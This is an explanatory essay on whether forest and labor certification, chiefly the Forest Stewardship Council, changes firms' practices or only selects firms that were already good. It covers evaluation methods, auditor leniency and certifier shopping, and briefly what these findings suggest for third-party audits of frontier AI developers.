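# What forest and labor certification outcomes predict about third-party certification of frontier AI safety

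## How third-party certification works and how its effects are measured

In third-party certification, a body that is neither the seller nor the buyer states in writing that a firm, site or product meets a published standard. Bartley's *Rules without Rights* traces the practice back to the early twentieth century, when the Underwriters' Laboratory, which American insurers had created, vouched for electrical safety. Since the 1990s, private bodies have also certified forests against environmental standards and factories against labor standards. According to Isman's *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification* (2024), roughly a tenth of world wood production is certified under the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) label, one of the most widespread of these labels.

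When certified firms look better than uncertified ones, certification may have improved them, or firms that were already better may have sought it. Anyone who wants to use certification as a policy needs to know which explanation is right, because a scheme that only attracts good firms doesn't change the industry's conduct.

Certification can both reward a company's existing practices and push it to change. In 1990 the Rainforest Alliance, an American nonprofit, certified the teak plantations of Perum Perhutani, Indonesia's state forestry company on Java. According to Bartley, the company already had farming practices meant to sustain the land and let residents farm there on a small scale, so the first certificates rewarded existing practices. Clashes between the company's armed guards and villagers then worsened, and in 2001 the Rainforest Alliance suspended the certificates. Several forests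 regained them after the company disarmed its guards and began a new production-sharing program. Pressure from certifiers seems to have prompted these changes, but Indonesia was also becoming a democracy in the same years, and we can't tell from one company's history what it would have done without a certificate to win back.

### The chain from standard to firm

A scheme like FSC's involves four kinds of organization: a standard-setter, certifiers, an accreditation body and the firms that manage forests. FSC is the standard-setter. It writes the standard and owns the label, and its members, who come from environmental groups, the wood industry and forest communities, vote on the core rules. FSC leaves inspections to certifiers, which are companies and nonprofits that send auditors to a forest, report what they find and decide whether to issue a certificate. (An auditor that inspects and reports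 but issues no certificate is not a certifier.) The accreditation body, Assurance Services International (ASI), licenses certifiers, inspects their work and can suspend them. Mills and traders hold their own certificates under a separate standard, so that products made from the wood can carry the label when they are sold.

Certifiers audit each forest every year, with a fuller audit in the first year and every fifth year. They look mainly for major violations, which are significant failures to comply with FSC's core rules. Examples include planned logging volumes that would not sustain the forest cover and insufficient protective clothing for workers. A certifier that finds five or more major violations in one audit must suspend the certificate. If it finds fewer, the firm must correct them and the certifier checks again after three months. Isman describes the reports from these audits as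 the main way certifiers enforce the standard, so they are also the main way certification could change what a firm does.

ASI inspects each certifier at least once a year. Its assessors either observe an audit or visit the forest afterward and compare what they see with the certifier's report. If ASI suspends a certifier, the firms that used it have six months to find another.

The forest firm chooses and pays the certifier that inspects it. Certifiers would not disclose their prices, so Isman surveyed forest managers and found a median fee of about $7,000 a year. Bureau Veritas, a large certifier, says on its web page *FSC® certification documents and standards* that its funding comes from clients' payments, which cover auditors' days, travel, administration and FSC fees.

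The certifier then pays both of the bodies above it. ASI (2015) set an application fee and an annual fee of €3,000 each for a certifier's first program, plus a standard rate of €950 per day of assessment. FSC charges an annual fee on the certificates in each certifier's portfolio. FSC's *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* (2023) sets the fee for a forest certificate at $10 plus a rate per hectare, with small, low-intensity and community forests exempt, and bases the fee for mills and traders on their turnover in forest products. FSC uses the income to write standards, market itself and protect its trademark, among other things. Certifiers owe the fee even if they don't collect it from their clients, though FSC expects them to pass it on. FSC's *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* (2025) announced a 5.7% rise from January 2026 and asked certifiers to inform certificate holders and adjust their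 prices.

Every body that checks the firm is therefore funded, directly or indirectly, by fees from certified firms. The incentive to keep firms certified is stronger for some of these bodies than for others. When a certificate ends, FSC loses its fee from the next quarter, but Isman puts that fee at only $55 to $160 for a certified forest of median size. The certifier loses thousands of dollars. ASI is also paid by the organizations it inspects, but an FSC certifier cannot switch to another accreditation body. FSC is ASI's only shareholder, though in 2017 it gave "full business control" to ASI's supervisory board. An outside assessor has also examined ASI against the requirements of ISEAL, an umbrella body for sustainability standards, according to ISEAL's *Assurance Services International*.

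FSC is fairly typical in letting firms pick their own certifier. Other major voluntary schemes do the same, including EU organic labelling and the management standards of the International Organization for Standardization. Isman names Fair Trade as a rare exception.

### Why buyers need a certificate at all

Economists classify goods by when buyers can learn their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give everyday examples. Petrol has well-known characteristics, while shoppers can inspect clothes before buying them and learn about a wine by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a category called credence goods. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in a review of the field, describe these as goods whose quality the buyer often cannot verify even after consumption. For example, a table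 made of wood from a well-managed forest looks and works like one made of wood from a ruined forest, so the owner cannot tell which it is by using it.

Much of the research on credence goods concerns mechanics and doctors. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines a credence good by the customer's ignorance of what he needs, which lets an expert sell him an unnecessary repair. The buyer of certified wood has a slightly different problem, because she knows what she wants but cannot tell whether she got it. A garage customer can see whether the car runs again and can ask for the old part back, while the wood buyer has no comparable check and must rely on someone who went to the forest.

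If buyers believe the certificate, sellers may get a higher price or reach customers who would otherwise turn them away. Voluntary certification depends on this incentive, which also makes the effects of certification hard to measure.

### Splitting the gap

A firm that already meets the standard can take the higher price without spending anything on improvements. Blackman and Rivera (2011), in *Producer-Level Benefits of Sustainability Certification*, point out that such firms therefore have strong incentives to join, and that a program which attracts mainly them will have little additional effect on anybody's behavior. The difference between certified and uncertified firms thus has two parts:

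observed gap = treatment effect + selection effect

The treatment effect is the change in a firm's practices that certification causes. The selection effect is the part of the gap between certified and uncertified firms that existed before certification.

In a hypothetical industry, certified firms score 80 on some measure of good practice and uncertified firms score 60. Records show that before the certified firms joined, they scored 78 and the others scored 60. Of the 20-point gap, 18 points (78 minus 60) are therefore selection and 2 points (80 minus 78) are change. A label-owner who advertised the 20-point gap would be reporting a true number but overstating the effect of certification tenfold.

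The answer depends on what the uncertified firms did in the meantime. If they rose from 57 to 60 while the certified firms rose from 78 to 80, the gap today would still be 20 points, but selection would account for 21 points and the treatment effect would be minus 1. This assumes that the certified firms would otherwise have improved as fast as the uncertified ones. Selection can also make certification look less useful than it is in a simple comparison. Isman cites research in which forests that later became certified had been losing more tree cover than others.

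Selection has some value because a price premium compensates firms that already manage their forests well for the cost of doing so. Isman counts this as one of two ways certification can protect forests. However, the premium does not improve badly managed forests.

### Matching, difference-in-differences and randomized trials

To find the treatment effect, a researcher has to estimate the counterfactual, which is what certified firms would have done without certification and which nobody can observe. Blackman and Rivera give two examples of simple comparisons that overstate the benefits of certification. If a researcher compares coffee farmers' incomes before and after certification, the estimate will include any rise in the world coffee price over that period. Comparing soil erosion on certified and uncertified farms is also misleading when the farmers who applied had already taken steps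 against erosion.

Matching improves on the comparison by pairing each certified firm with a similar uncertified one and comparing only within the pairs. A study of farms, for example, might match on size, the farmer's education and history of conservation. In the example above, the researcher would look for uncertified firms that used to score about 78, and there may be very few of them. Matching also works only on recorded characteristics. If better managers are the ones who seek certification, and the data don't include management skill, the researcher will mistake the effect of that skill for an effect of certification.

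Difference-in-differences compares changes in firms' scores rather than their levels. If certified firms' scores rise by 2 points and uncertified firms' scores stay the same, the estimated effect of certification is 2 points. This method removes constant differences between the groups, including those due to unmeasured management skill, as long as that skill's influence on scores stays the same. It assumes that without certification, both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount. That assumption fails if, for example, a firm gets a new owner who cleans up the operation and applies for a certificate in the same year. Similar trends in earlier years make the assumption more believable but don't prove it.

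The starting date also affects the estimate. A forest firm has to correct major violations before it can be certified, so some of the improvement comes before the certificate. If the 78 in the example is a score from the month before certification, and the firms had scored 70 when they decided to apply, then certification caused up to 8 of the 18 points attributed to selection.

A randomized trial prevents selection from biasing the comparison. The researcher draws lots to decide which firms get certified, from a group that wants certification and qualifies for it. With enough firms, the winners and losers are alike on average in every respect, measured or not. But whoever runs the scheme has to build the lottery in from the start. The result also holds for firms that wanted to join, and is weak evidence about those that never would. And if firms have to meet the standard before they can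 enter the draw, both groups have already made their improvements, so the trial will miss those improvements.

Long-term effects are hard to measure with any of these designs. Most evaluations cover only the first few years, and Blackman and Rivera note that the full effect of some logging practices on forest regrowth may not appear for many years.

Their review found that few studies had cleared these hurdles by 2011. They collected 46 peer-reviewed studies of certified bananas, coffee, fish, forest products and tourism, and judged that 11 had a credible counterfactual. Four of those 11 showed benefits for producers, all of them economic. Only two of the 11 examined environmental effects, and neither found a benefit. None of the 46 used a randomized design or difference-in-differences, and none of the 11 credible ones dealt with forests. The studies therefore provided little evidence for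 or against certification. Researchers have since produced better studies, particularly of forests, often by combining the methods to compare changes over time in forests that were similar to begin with.

### When the auditor's report is in doubt

Every method above needs trustworthy scores, and the easiest scores to get are the auditors' own. An audit may list no violations because the site complies or because the auditor was lenient. Auditor capture occurs when auditors serve the interests of the firms they audit, usually because those firms choose and pay them. It can happen without bribes or forged reports. FSC auditors check only some of the criteria at each visit and have some freedom in choosing which, so an auditor who wants to be rehired can pick the criteria the firm is most likely to meet. A firm can also engage in certifier shopping, choosing the certifier it expects to be most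 lenient.

Isman sets out the temptation in a model of a certifier, its clients and the buyers. In her numerical illustration a good product is worth 1 to buyers and a bad one nothing. Good quality costs the supplier 1/4, and verifying it costs the certifier 1/4. An honest certifier can therefore earn at most 1/2 per period. A dishonest one skips the inspection, lets the supplier skip the quality and collects the whole 1. In a single encounter the certifier always cheats. Over many periods it has something to lose, because buyers who learn of a fraud stop buying. Honesty pays when

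chance of discovery × value of future honest profits ≥ costs saved by cheating

Suppose the certifier values income a year from now at 90% of income today. Its future honest profits are worth 4.5, and it stays honest if buyers discover at least one fraud in nine. Wine buyers would easily discover that many. With a credence good, discovery depends on a journalist, a campaign group or a government happening to look, so the odds can be far lower.

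In the model, accreditation has two opposing effects on a certifier's incentive to cheat. The certifier must spend part of the cost of a real audit on proving its competence, so it saves less by cheating. Accreditation fees also reduce its future profits, though, which leaves it less to lose if it is caught. On balance, accreditation can prevent fraud only if it is compulsory or buyers know enough to insist on it.

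Researchers therefore need to measure outcomes without relying on the auditor. For forests, they usually use satellite images of tree cover. The auditor's clients don't pay for these images, but the images provide no information about wages or safety equipment. Elsewhere, researchers can use back-checks, in which independent inspectors re-inspect a sample of audited sites.

These questions now apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because US states began to legislate for third-party auditing of them in 2026. The safety of such a model is largely a credence quality. Customers can judge whether its answers are useful, but not how carefully the developer looked for dangerous abilities before release or whether it followed its own safety rules. If the developers that accept outside auditors turn out to be more careful, the audits may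 have made them so, or they may have been careful already. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, a favorable report will raise the same doubt as a clean forest audit.

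## Did Forest Stewardship Council certification change how forests are managed?

Governments at the 1992 Earth Summit failed to agree on an international convention to stem tropical deforestation, and conservation organizations launched FSC the following year to address the problem through the market. Researchers have tested FSC's effect on deforestation more often than any other effect, partly because of this history and partly because satellites record tree cover almost everywhere. The studies with the strongest comparison groups have mostly not found that certification reduces deforestation. Large mammals are much more common in certified than in uncertified logging areas in Central Africa, but nobody counted the animals there before certification.

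### What the standard asks of a forest manager

FSC first published its principles in 1994 and has revised them since. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) lists the ten principles in the 2012 version, along with dozens of more detailed criteria. Some criteria require managers to keep harvests at a level the forest can sustain, protect rare species and look after areas of high conservation value. Others require living wages, safe working conditions and the prior consent of indigenous people. Many concern paperwork, such as a management plan with verifiable targets and a system for tracking wood.

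More than two dozen countries have national standards that turn the criteria into local requirements. In Sweden, certified owners must leave at least 10 trees and 3 high stumps on each hectare they fell, as habitat for other species (Villalobos, Coria and Nordén, 2018, *Has forest certification reduced forest degradation in Sweden?*). They must also set aside at least 5% of their forestland for conservation.

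Certified firms still log forests, so researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Deforestation removes an area's tree cover, while degradation leaves the forest standing but in worse condition, for instance with fewer old trees. A firm that cuts only selected trees may cause a lot of degradation and very little deforestation.

### Tree cover in Mexico, Peru and Indonesia

By 2014 Mexico had 48 certified forests, the third-highest number in the developing world. Blackman and colleagues studied 64 forests that were certified at some point and 2,946 that never were. They used satellite images to measure the share of each forest cleared each year from 2001 to 2012. They compared the certified forests with all the never-certified ones, with a smaller matched group, and with themselves in years when they were uncertified. Each comparison was based on changes over time in the same forests, as in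 difference-in-differences.

The average forest lost about 0.11% of its area a year. Certification appeared to raise this by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, but none of the estimates differed significantly from zero. The researchers also found no effect in the two years before certification, in any of the ten years after it, in either the north or the south, or in forests where loggers take only selected trees. The journal version, *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (2018), reached the same conclusion.

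These results make a large improvement unlikely but do not rule out a modest one. In the matched comparison, the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease in clearing of about a quarter to an increase of about four-fifths. The possibility of a modest improvement matters because the review *What influences the effectiveness of forest conservation interventions* found that evaluations of forest conservation measures in tropical developing countries most often report significant but modest effects on deforestation.

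Mexico's certified forests were clearly a selected group. Promoters of certification at first concentrated on forests that were already well managed. Certified forests were on average about six times as large as uncertified ones and farther from cities. Yet both groups lost about 0.1% of their area a year to deforestation, so there was hardly any difference for either selection or certification to explain.

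Loggers in Peru had more to correct, since government inspectors found that about 60% of the timber they checked was illegal. The state grants firms 40-year logging rights over areas called concessions. *Forest concessions and eco-certifications in the Peruvian Amazon* (Rico-Straffon, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tracked forest loss in 513 concessions from 1986 to 2018. Of these, 32 held an FSC certificate at some time, the earliest from 2006. The paper compared them only with other concessions, because no forest outside the concession system had an FSC certificate.

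The Peruvian study had 20 years of data from before the first certificate, an advantage over the Mexican study, whose images begin in 2001, when several of the forests were already certified. Over those 20 years, the two groups of Peruvian concessions lost forest at similar rates. After certification, estimated losses were slightly lower in the certified concessions than in the uncertified ones. The difference was significant in two of the six years estimated, but significant differences appeared with some variations of the method and not others. The researchers concluded that certification had no significant impact.

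The most favorable result for tree cover comes from Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) studied villages whose land overlapped four concessions certified between 2005 and 2007. It matched 67 of them with 33 similar villages in uncertified concessions, and estimated that certification increased forest cover by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the result is significant only at the 10% level.

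There are also reasons to doubt the size of the estimate. For each village, the researchers calculated

score = change in forest cover from 2006 to 2008 − change from 2000 to 2006

and then subtracted the score of the matched village. The published formula compares a two-year change with a six-year change without converting either to a yearly rate. Suppose a village loses one point of forest cover every year throughout. Its score is −2 − (−6) = +4, an apparent improvement although nothing has changed. If the certified villages had been losing forest faster than their matches all along, the formula would count part of that difference as a benefit of certification.

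Miteva and colleagues report that forest cover recovered faster in the certified concessions after 2006, so some of the effect may be real. But the data from the 67 villages reflect the decisions of only four companies. Some of these companies may have begun to comply soon after 2000, which the study treats as before certification.

### Damage to forests that remain standing

Blackman and colleagues suggested that certification might reduce degradation, which their images could not detect. Sweden is a good place to test this because the government collects the data. Inspectors from the Swedish Forest Agency visit a random sample of felling sites unannounced, once before the felling and again about a year later. They record how much of the sensitive habitat, waterside buffer zones and unusual trees survived. Neither the owner nor the certifier pays for these visits, so the results avoid the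 main weakness of an auditor's own report.

Villalobos and colleagues telephoned the owners to ask whether FSC or its rival, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), had certified them. They got usable answers for 763 sites felled between 1999 and 2011, of which 247 were certified at the time. Owners had cut into the protected areas at 62% of the certified sites and 66% of the uncertified ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Among similar sites, the certified ones did 7 percentage points worse, again well within the margin of error.

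In a separate sample of 1,065 sites, owners who were certified at some time did not leave significantly more trees or high stumps than other owners, once the researchers accounted for county and year. A simple comparison is misleading here because certification was more common in southern counties and in later years. Without the adjustment, certified owners had left 9.4 trees per hectare against 7.9 for the others, and 1.7 high stumps against 1.3, and both differences were statistically significant. In a third dataset, FSC-certified owners had set aside 8.3% of their forest for conservation and uncertified owners 7.3%, which was also not a significant difference.

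Most of the 247 certified sites failed the standard on protected areas that the Swedish Forestry Act requires owners to preserve anyway. This suggests that certification did not simply attract owners who already met the standard, and it seems to have added little enforcement to the law. Villalobos and colleagues recommend stricter standards and better monitoring, but on this evidence a stricter standard would achieve little without enforcement.

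The Swedish results apply only to small private owners, because all the major forest companies held FSC certificates and there were no uncertified companies to compare them with. Only 53 of the 763 sites had an FSC certificate alone, so the study is better evidence about certification in general than about FSC.

*When do extraction rights help forests?* (Rico-Straffon, Wang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the Peruvian concessions using new satellite data that include degradation, and analyzed three logging regions separately. Certification reduced neither deforestation nor degradation. The concessions did better than expected, because land under uncertified logging rights was less likely to go from degraded to deforested. Long-term rights to the timber may therefore have protected the forest more than certification did.

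### Wildlife and workers in Central Africa

Satellite data on tree cover don't show how many elephants live in a forest. In the Congo Basin, logging harms large animals mainly because hunters use the roads that loggers build. FSC-certified companies close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat, provide workers with other meat and send out rangers. If these measures work, large animals should benefit even where the tree cover stays the same.

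*FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, 2024) compared each of seven certified concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with the nearest uncertified one of similar terrain and forest type. Automatic cameras at 474 locations took nearly 1.3 million photos between 2018 and 2021, usually running for two to three months at each location. They recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions as in the uncertified ones.

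Encounter rates for mammals over 100 kg were 2.7 times as high in certified concessions as in uncertified ones. They were 2.5 times as high for mammals of 30 to 100 kg and 3.5 times as high for those of 10 to 30 kg. Forest elephants appeared 2.5 times as often in certified concessions. Rates for mammals under 10 kg did not differ. Field teams also found fewer snares, cartridges and hunting camps in the certified concessions.

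We would expect this pattern if less hunting explained the difference, since hunters prefer large animals and large species recover slowly. Zwerts and colleagues also chose camera sites at similar distances from roads, rivers, settlements and protected areas. For animals above 10 kg, the certified concession had the higher rate in all seven pairs. Seven pairs is a small sample, but a result this consistent is hard to dismiss as chance.

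It is harder to tell whether certification caused the difference. The certified concessions belonged to only five companies, and a company that was already controlling poachers would have had more elephants and found it easier to qualify. *Monitoring Great Ape and Elephant Abundance at Large Spatial Scales* reports that the Kabo concession received the Congo Basin's first certificate in May 2006. A difference could have developed over the following years, but without counts from before certification, nobody can subtract any difference that already existed. One certified company also refused the researchers access.

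Elephants complicate the comparison further because they avoid places where people hunt them and can range over several concessions. An elephant that moves from an uncertified concession to a certified one lowers one count and raises the other without changing the total. The ratio of 2.5 may therefore overstate how many elephants certification saved, even if certification caused the difference.

There is less evidence about the effects on forest workers. Zwerts and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Cerutti and colleagues in which certification in Central Africa was associated with better working and living conditions for employees. In Peru, full compliance with FSC's standard means putting workers on the payroll with health benefits, which Rico-Straffon and colleagues describe as uncommon in uncertified concessions. So a company that joined would often have had to change its employment practices,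 if its certifier enforced the rule.

In Kalimantan, Miteva and colleagues found that certification reduced the share of villages reporting respiratory infections by 32 percentage points and the share relying mainly on firewood by 33 points. They found no significant effect on the number of local health posts or street lighting. The reductions are large for such a short period, and they come from the same calculation that makes the forest-cover estimate doubtful. The figures also describe whole villages, so they are not direct evidence of loggers' pay or safety.

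### What auditors told firms to change

Corrective action requests are a more direct record of what certifiers ask firms to do. Each one lists a change that a manager must make to obtain or keep a certificate. Blackman and colleagues review several studies of these requests, and the studies disagree.

In Mexico, Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage (2014) found that most of the more than 1,000 corrective action requests made to 35 forests dealt with minor procedural issues. The requests focused more on social, economic and legal matters than on changes in the forest. In Bolivia, Nebel and colleagues (2005) found that most requests concerned small problems that managers could easily correct, probably because the certified forests had been among the best beforehand. Both findings suggest that certification tended to select forests that were already well managed, though the Mexican requests also suggest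 that it changed some things that satellites don't record.

Newsom and Hewitt (2005) reached a more favorable conclusion from the records of 129 certified forests in 21 countries, where most of the certifier's requests called for substantive changes on the ground. The Rainforest Alliance published the study, and its SmartWood program had certified the forests, so it had an interest in the result. The difference between these studies may still be real, because forests and certifiers vary.

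A corrective action request shows that an auditor demanded a change. Uncertified firms receive no requests, so we can't tell from the records whether they were making the same changes because of a new law or a new buyer. The records also omit violations that the auditor missed or ignored, and improvements that a firm made before its first audit. A long list of requests may mean that the forest was badly managed or that the auditor was thorough.

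The same problem affects evidence of progress over time. Peña-Claros and colleagues (2009) studied 123 forests in Latin America and the Caribbean and found that auditors raised a given issue less often at recertification than at first certification. Managers may well have fixed the problems, but auditors who want to be rehired may also have become more lenient, and the worst managers may have dropped out before recertification. In Mexico, at least 100 forests had obtained certificates since 1996, and most had not kept them.

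Sweden is one of the few places where auditors' requests can be compared with independent inspections. A report for the conservation group WWF, which Villalobos and colleagues cite, found that auditors there mostly raised environmental problems between 1997 and 2005. The serious ones usually involved a failure to leave trees and dead wood or to conserve habitats. Yet government inspectors found no significant improvement in these same practices on certified land. FSC in Sweden at first targeted large companies, which the inspection study excludes, so the requests may have led to changes on company land that nobody has measured.

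### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers choose to measure. The forests in the Mexican study were losing only about 0.1 percent of their area a year, so certification had little deforestation to prevent. Hunting is widespread in Central Africa, so a company that controls it can make a visible difference. A study in Peru, which Zwerts and colleagues cite, found no effect of certification on the number of bird species. But birds travel farther than most mammals, so they may be a poor indicator of how one company manages its land.

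Studies with weak comparisons also tend to favor certification. Blackman and colleagues observe that studies that don't control for selection reach more optimistic conclusions, as do studies in the United States. The favorable American evidence includes simple comparisons of certified and uncertified landowners. In another study, researchers emailed certified managers in the United States and Canada to ask what they had changed. The managers reported substantial changes, but they had a reason to defend a label they had paid for.

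The state of the forests before certification matters too. In the Brazilian Amazon, Barbosa de Lima and colleagues (2009) found only minor effects, which they attributed to the best-managed forests having sought certification. Poor conditions leave more room for improvement, but certification doesn't always improve them. In Peru, where illegal logging was common, certification made no measurable difference to forest loss.

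The evidence gives little support for the idea that FSC certification reduces deforestation, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. There is stronger evidence for selection, both in the characteristics of Mexico's certified forests and in what auditors asked of firms in Bolivia. The Swedish sites fit neither explanation, because owners cut into protected areas at most certified sites, about as often as at uncertified ones. The best evidence that certification changed management comes from Central Africa, where it may well have protected large mammals.

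FSC describes its mission as "environmentally appropriate, socially beneficial, and economically viable" forest management, which is a much broader aim than preserving tree cover. FSC can reasonably cite this broader aim in response to critics who rely on the Mexican study and the first Peruvian one, since neither tested most of what the standard requires, but the argument is weaker against the Swedish study, which tested specific requirements. FSC's own research portal lists the Swedish study and its conclusion that certification has not halted forest degradation.

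Better records would help show whether certification changed how forests are managed. Romero, Sills and colleagues argued that after more than 20 years, FSC certification of tropical forests was due for a stringent evaluation that ruled out rival explanations. Miteva and colleagues point out that FSC's program does not require detailed data collection, and they want certification to include it. For example, if FSC required companies to count large mammals when they applied, researchers could compare later counts with the original ones and see how much of the difference between certified and uncertified concessions arose after certification.

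## Lenient and strict certifiers within the Forest Stewardship Council

Lenient auditing may be one reason FSC certification has had so little measurable effect on forests. Buyers see the same label whichever certifier a forest manager picks. In the first chapter of her thesis (catalogued under the name Johanna Obst), Isman estimates how much certifiers differ in strictness and how much managers will pay for a lenient one. She also simulates what would happen if FSC made the lenient certifiers stricter.

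### How far certifiers differ

Isman collected FSC's public records on forests that held a certificate for at least one year between 2015 and 2019. Her analysis covers regions, including the Americas and large parts of Asia, that have about a third of all FSC certificates. For each forest and year, she recorded whether it was certified, which certifier it used and how many major violations the certifier reported. This gave her 6,250 yearly decisions and 3,810 audit results. Certifiers reported an average of 0.6 major violations per audit. They reported none in three-quarters of audits and five or more, enough to require suspension, in 2%. Isman also surveyed managers about their fees and used the 387 replies to estimate what each certifier would have charged each forest.

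A certifier's average number of reported violations doesn't reveal how strict it is, because badly managed forests may choose lenient certifiers. A lenient certifier with bad forests could report more violations than a strict one with good forests. Isman therefore splits the expected number of reports into two factors:

expected violation reports = certifier's rigor × baseline violations

A forest's baseline violations are the number that the largest certifier would report there in an ordinary audit. A certifier's rigor is the fraction of that number it would report. If the largest certifier would report two violations and another would report one, the other certifier's rigor is 0.5. Isman predicts baseline violations from characteristics of the forest and its country. She also adjusts for unrecorded characteristics, such as a manager's motivation, that could affect both compliance and the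 choice of certifier.

Seven large certifiers, which Isman identifies only by number, handled over 90% of the forests. In the same circumstances, the strictest reports 54% more violations than the largest certifier, and the most lenient reports 44% fewer. The most lenient therefore finds, or chooses to report, just over a third as many violations as the strictest.

ASI's suspensions give this ranking some support. Between 2010 and 2020, ASI suspended two of the seven certifiers in at least some countries, and both are among the three most lenient in Isman's estimates. They are also the only two of the seven that are publicly traded. But the third of the most lenient certifiers is a nonprofit, so the pursuit of profit can't fully explain leniency.

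Certifiers reported 121% more violations when ASI inspected their work, which happened in only 3% of audits. Auditors may normally overlook more than half of the violations they could report, or they may be unusually zealous when watched. ASI also chooses which audits to inspect partly based on signs of leniency or poor compliance. Isman controls for many of these signs, but any she missed would inflate the estimate. Distance seems to matter too, since certifiers reported 29% fewer violations when they worked 10,000 km farther from their headquarters.

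The forest still predicts an audit's result much better than the certifier does. Information about the forest reduced the error in Isman's predictions by 11%, and adding information about the certifier reduced it by another two percentage points.

### What managers will pay for leniency

Isman models each year in three stages. Certifiers first set their fees. Managers then decide whether to seek certification and which certifier to use. Finally, certifiers audit the forests and report violations, which the managers must pay to correct. Managers think ahead to the audit when they choose, so Isman estimates the stages in reverse order.

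A lenient certifier may have many clients for other reasons, such as a reputation for good service. Isman therefore compares the same certifier across regions and years. Its expected rigor varies mainly because ASI inspects it more often in some places than in others. Isman finds that managers prefer a certifier when they expect it to report fewer violations.

On average, a manager would pay $4,123 more a year for a certifier one standard deviation more lenient than its competitors, meaning one that reports a share of the baseline violations that is about 20 percentage points lower. This premium is over 40% of the average fee and about half of what the average forest gains from certification after costs. The median manager would pay about $22,600 to avoid one reported violation. A few corrections require the firm to cut less timber and can cost more than $100,000, though many require only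 cheap equipment, such as protective clothing for loggers.

Managers nevertheless rarely shop for a new certifier once they have one. They switched in only 3% of the yearly decisions, and they valued staying with last year's certifier at about $3,500, nearly as much as they valued leniency. FSC also requires a firm to correct any major violations before it transfers, so a manager can't escape a bad report by changing certifiers. Leniency therefore matters mainly when a forest first joins, or when ASI suspends its certifier and the manager has to choose again.

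Isman found no sign that managers of the worst-managed forests disliked rigor more than other managers did. This result fits the theory less well, since those managers should have the most to gain from a lenient auditor. Her estimates are too imprecise to rule out such a difference, but they don't show that certifier shopping is concentrated among the firms that most need a strict audit.

### Stricter audits and the forests that leave

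If certifiers report more violations, forest managers have to pay for more corrections. Certification is voluntary, and the median forest in Isman's model gains only about $9,000 a year from it after fees and corrections, so a moderate increase in costs can lead some managers to leave. Where the law requires audits, as it did for the factories in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, firms can't respond to a strict auditor by dropping out.

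A toy case with invented numbers shows the consequence. Suppose there are 100 certified forests, auditors have rigor r, each forest that stays improves by r, and 100 − r forests stay. The total improvement is r(100 − r):

| Rigor | Forests that stay | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |

Raising rigor from 20 to 80 quadruples the improvement in each certified forest, but the total improvement stays the same because only a quarter as many forests are certified.

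Isman finds the same rise and fall when she simulates 2019 with a higher minimum level of rigor. Certifiers below the minimum move up to it, and the others don't change. She measures quality by the number of violations that certifiers report, because firms must correct them. Doubling the minimum improves quality among certified forests by 13%, while the share of forests without a certificate rises by only four percentage points, from 23%. Total quality peaks at a gain of 12%, when the minimum is 160% above its actual level. If the minimum rises by more than about 250%, total quality falls below its original level. If every certifier had to be stricter than the strictest one is now, almost every forest would give up certification.

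FSC can't set a certifier's rigor directly, but ASI can suspend certifiers that are too lenient. Isman compares suspending them with a hypothetical reform that keeps them in business but makes them as strict as the next most lenient certifier.

| Certifiers targeted | Certified forests lost if suspended | Change in total quality if suspended | Certified forests lost if made stricter | Change in total quality if made stricter |
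|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most lenient | 5.9% | +2.5% | 1.2% | +0.7% |
| Two most lenient | 12.9% | +3.7% | 5.9% | +3.3% |
| Three most lenient | 15.1% | +4.9% | 10.7% | +7.9% |

Suspending the most lenient certifier drives more forests out of certification than making it slightly stricter does, because every client has to find a new certifier and some would rather give up the label. But suspension also does more good in the model, because some of the forests that stay move to a much stricter certifier.

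Isman estimates that suspending the most lenient certifier would bring a net benefit of about $23 million a year. Forest firms would lose $0.5 million and the suspended certifier $1.5 million, while its competitors would gain $1.2 million. Nearly all of the net benefit would go to consumers, whose gain is estimated from surveys in which the median respondent would pay 10% more for certified products. As Isman acknowledges, people often say they would pay more than they actually do, so the $23 million estimate is much less reliable than the predicted changes in participation.

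These predictions come from a structural model, a set of equations that describe how firms make decisions. Isman estimates the equations from past behavior and uses them to predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. The predictions depend on her assumption that the price premium for certified wood stays the same. Buyers might pay more for a label they trusted more, and fewer forests would then leave. She also assumes that the forests' violations stay the same, but managers who expected a strict audit might fix problems beforehand, and the model doesn't account for that improvement.

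Her measure of quality weights all major violations equally, so a missing helmet counts as much as an unsustainable harvest. A forest that drops out scores zero, whether it keeps or abandons its earlier improvements. The data don't include forests that never joined.

The results also depend heavily on a statistical correction. Popular certifiers can charge more and attract more inspections from ASI, which makes managers look less averse to fees and rigor than they are. Correcting for this raised Isman's estimates of both aversions more than tenfold. Her margins of error don't yet include all the uncertainty from earlier steps of the calculation. The evidence that strictness drives some forests out is therefore more convincing than the estimate that total quality peaks at an increase of 160%.

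### The rule on intact forests

FSC made its standard stricter in 2014, which let Isman and three co-authors study the same trade-off without a simulation. FSC's members voted to protect intact forest landscapes, unbroken areas of at least 500 square kilometers with no human activity visible from satellites. From January 2017, the default rule required certified companies to preserve at least 80% of the intact forest in the area they managed. Critics warned that many companies would give up their certificates instead.

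The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare concessions that were at least 30% intact forest with concessions that had none. They found no significant change in certification across Russia, Canada, Brazil and the Congo Basin. The effect could have been anything from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 3. In Russia alone, certification of concessions with intact forest was 3 to 22 percentage points lower by 2021 than it would otherwise have been.

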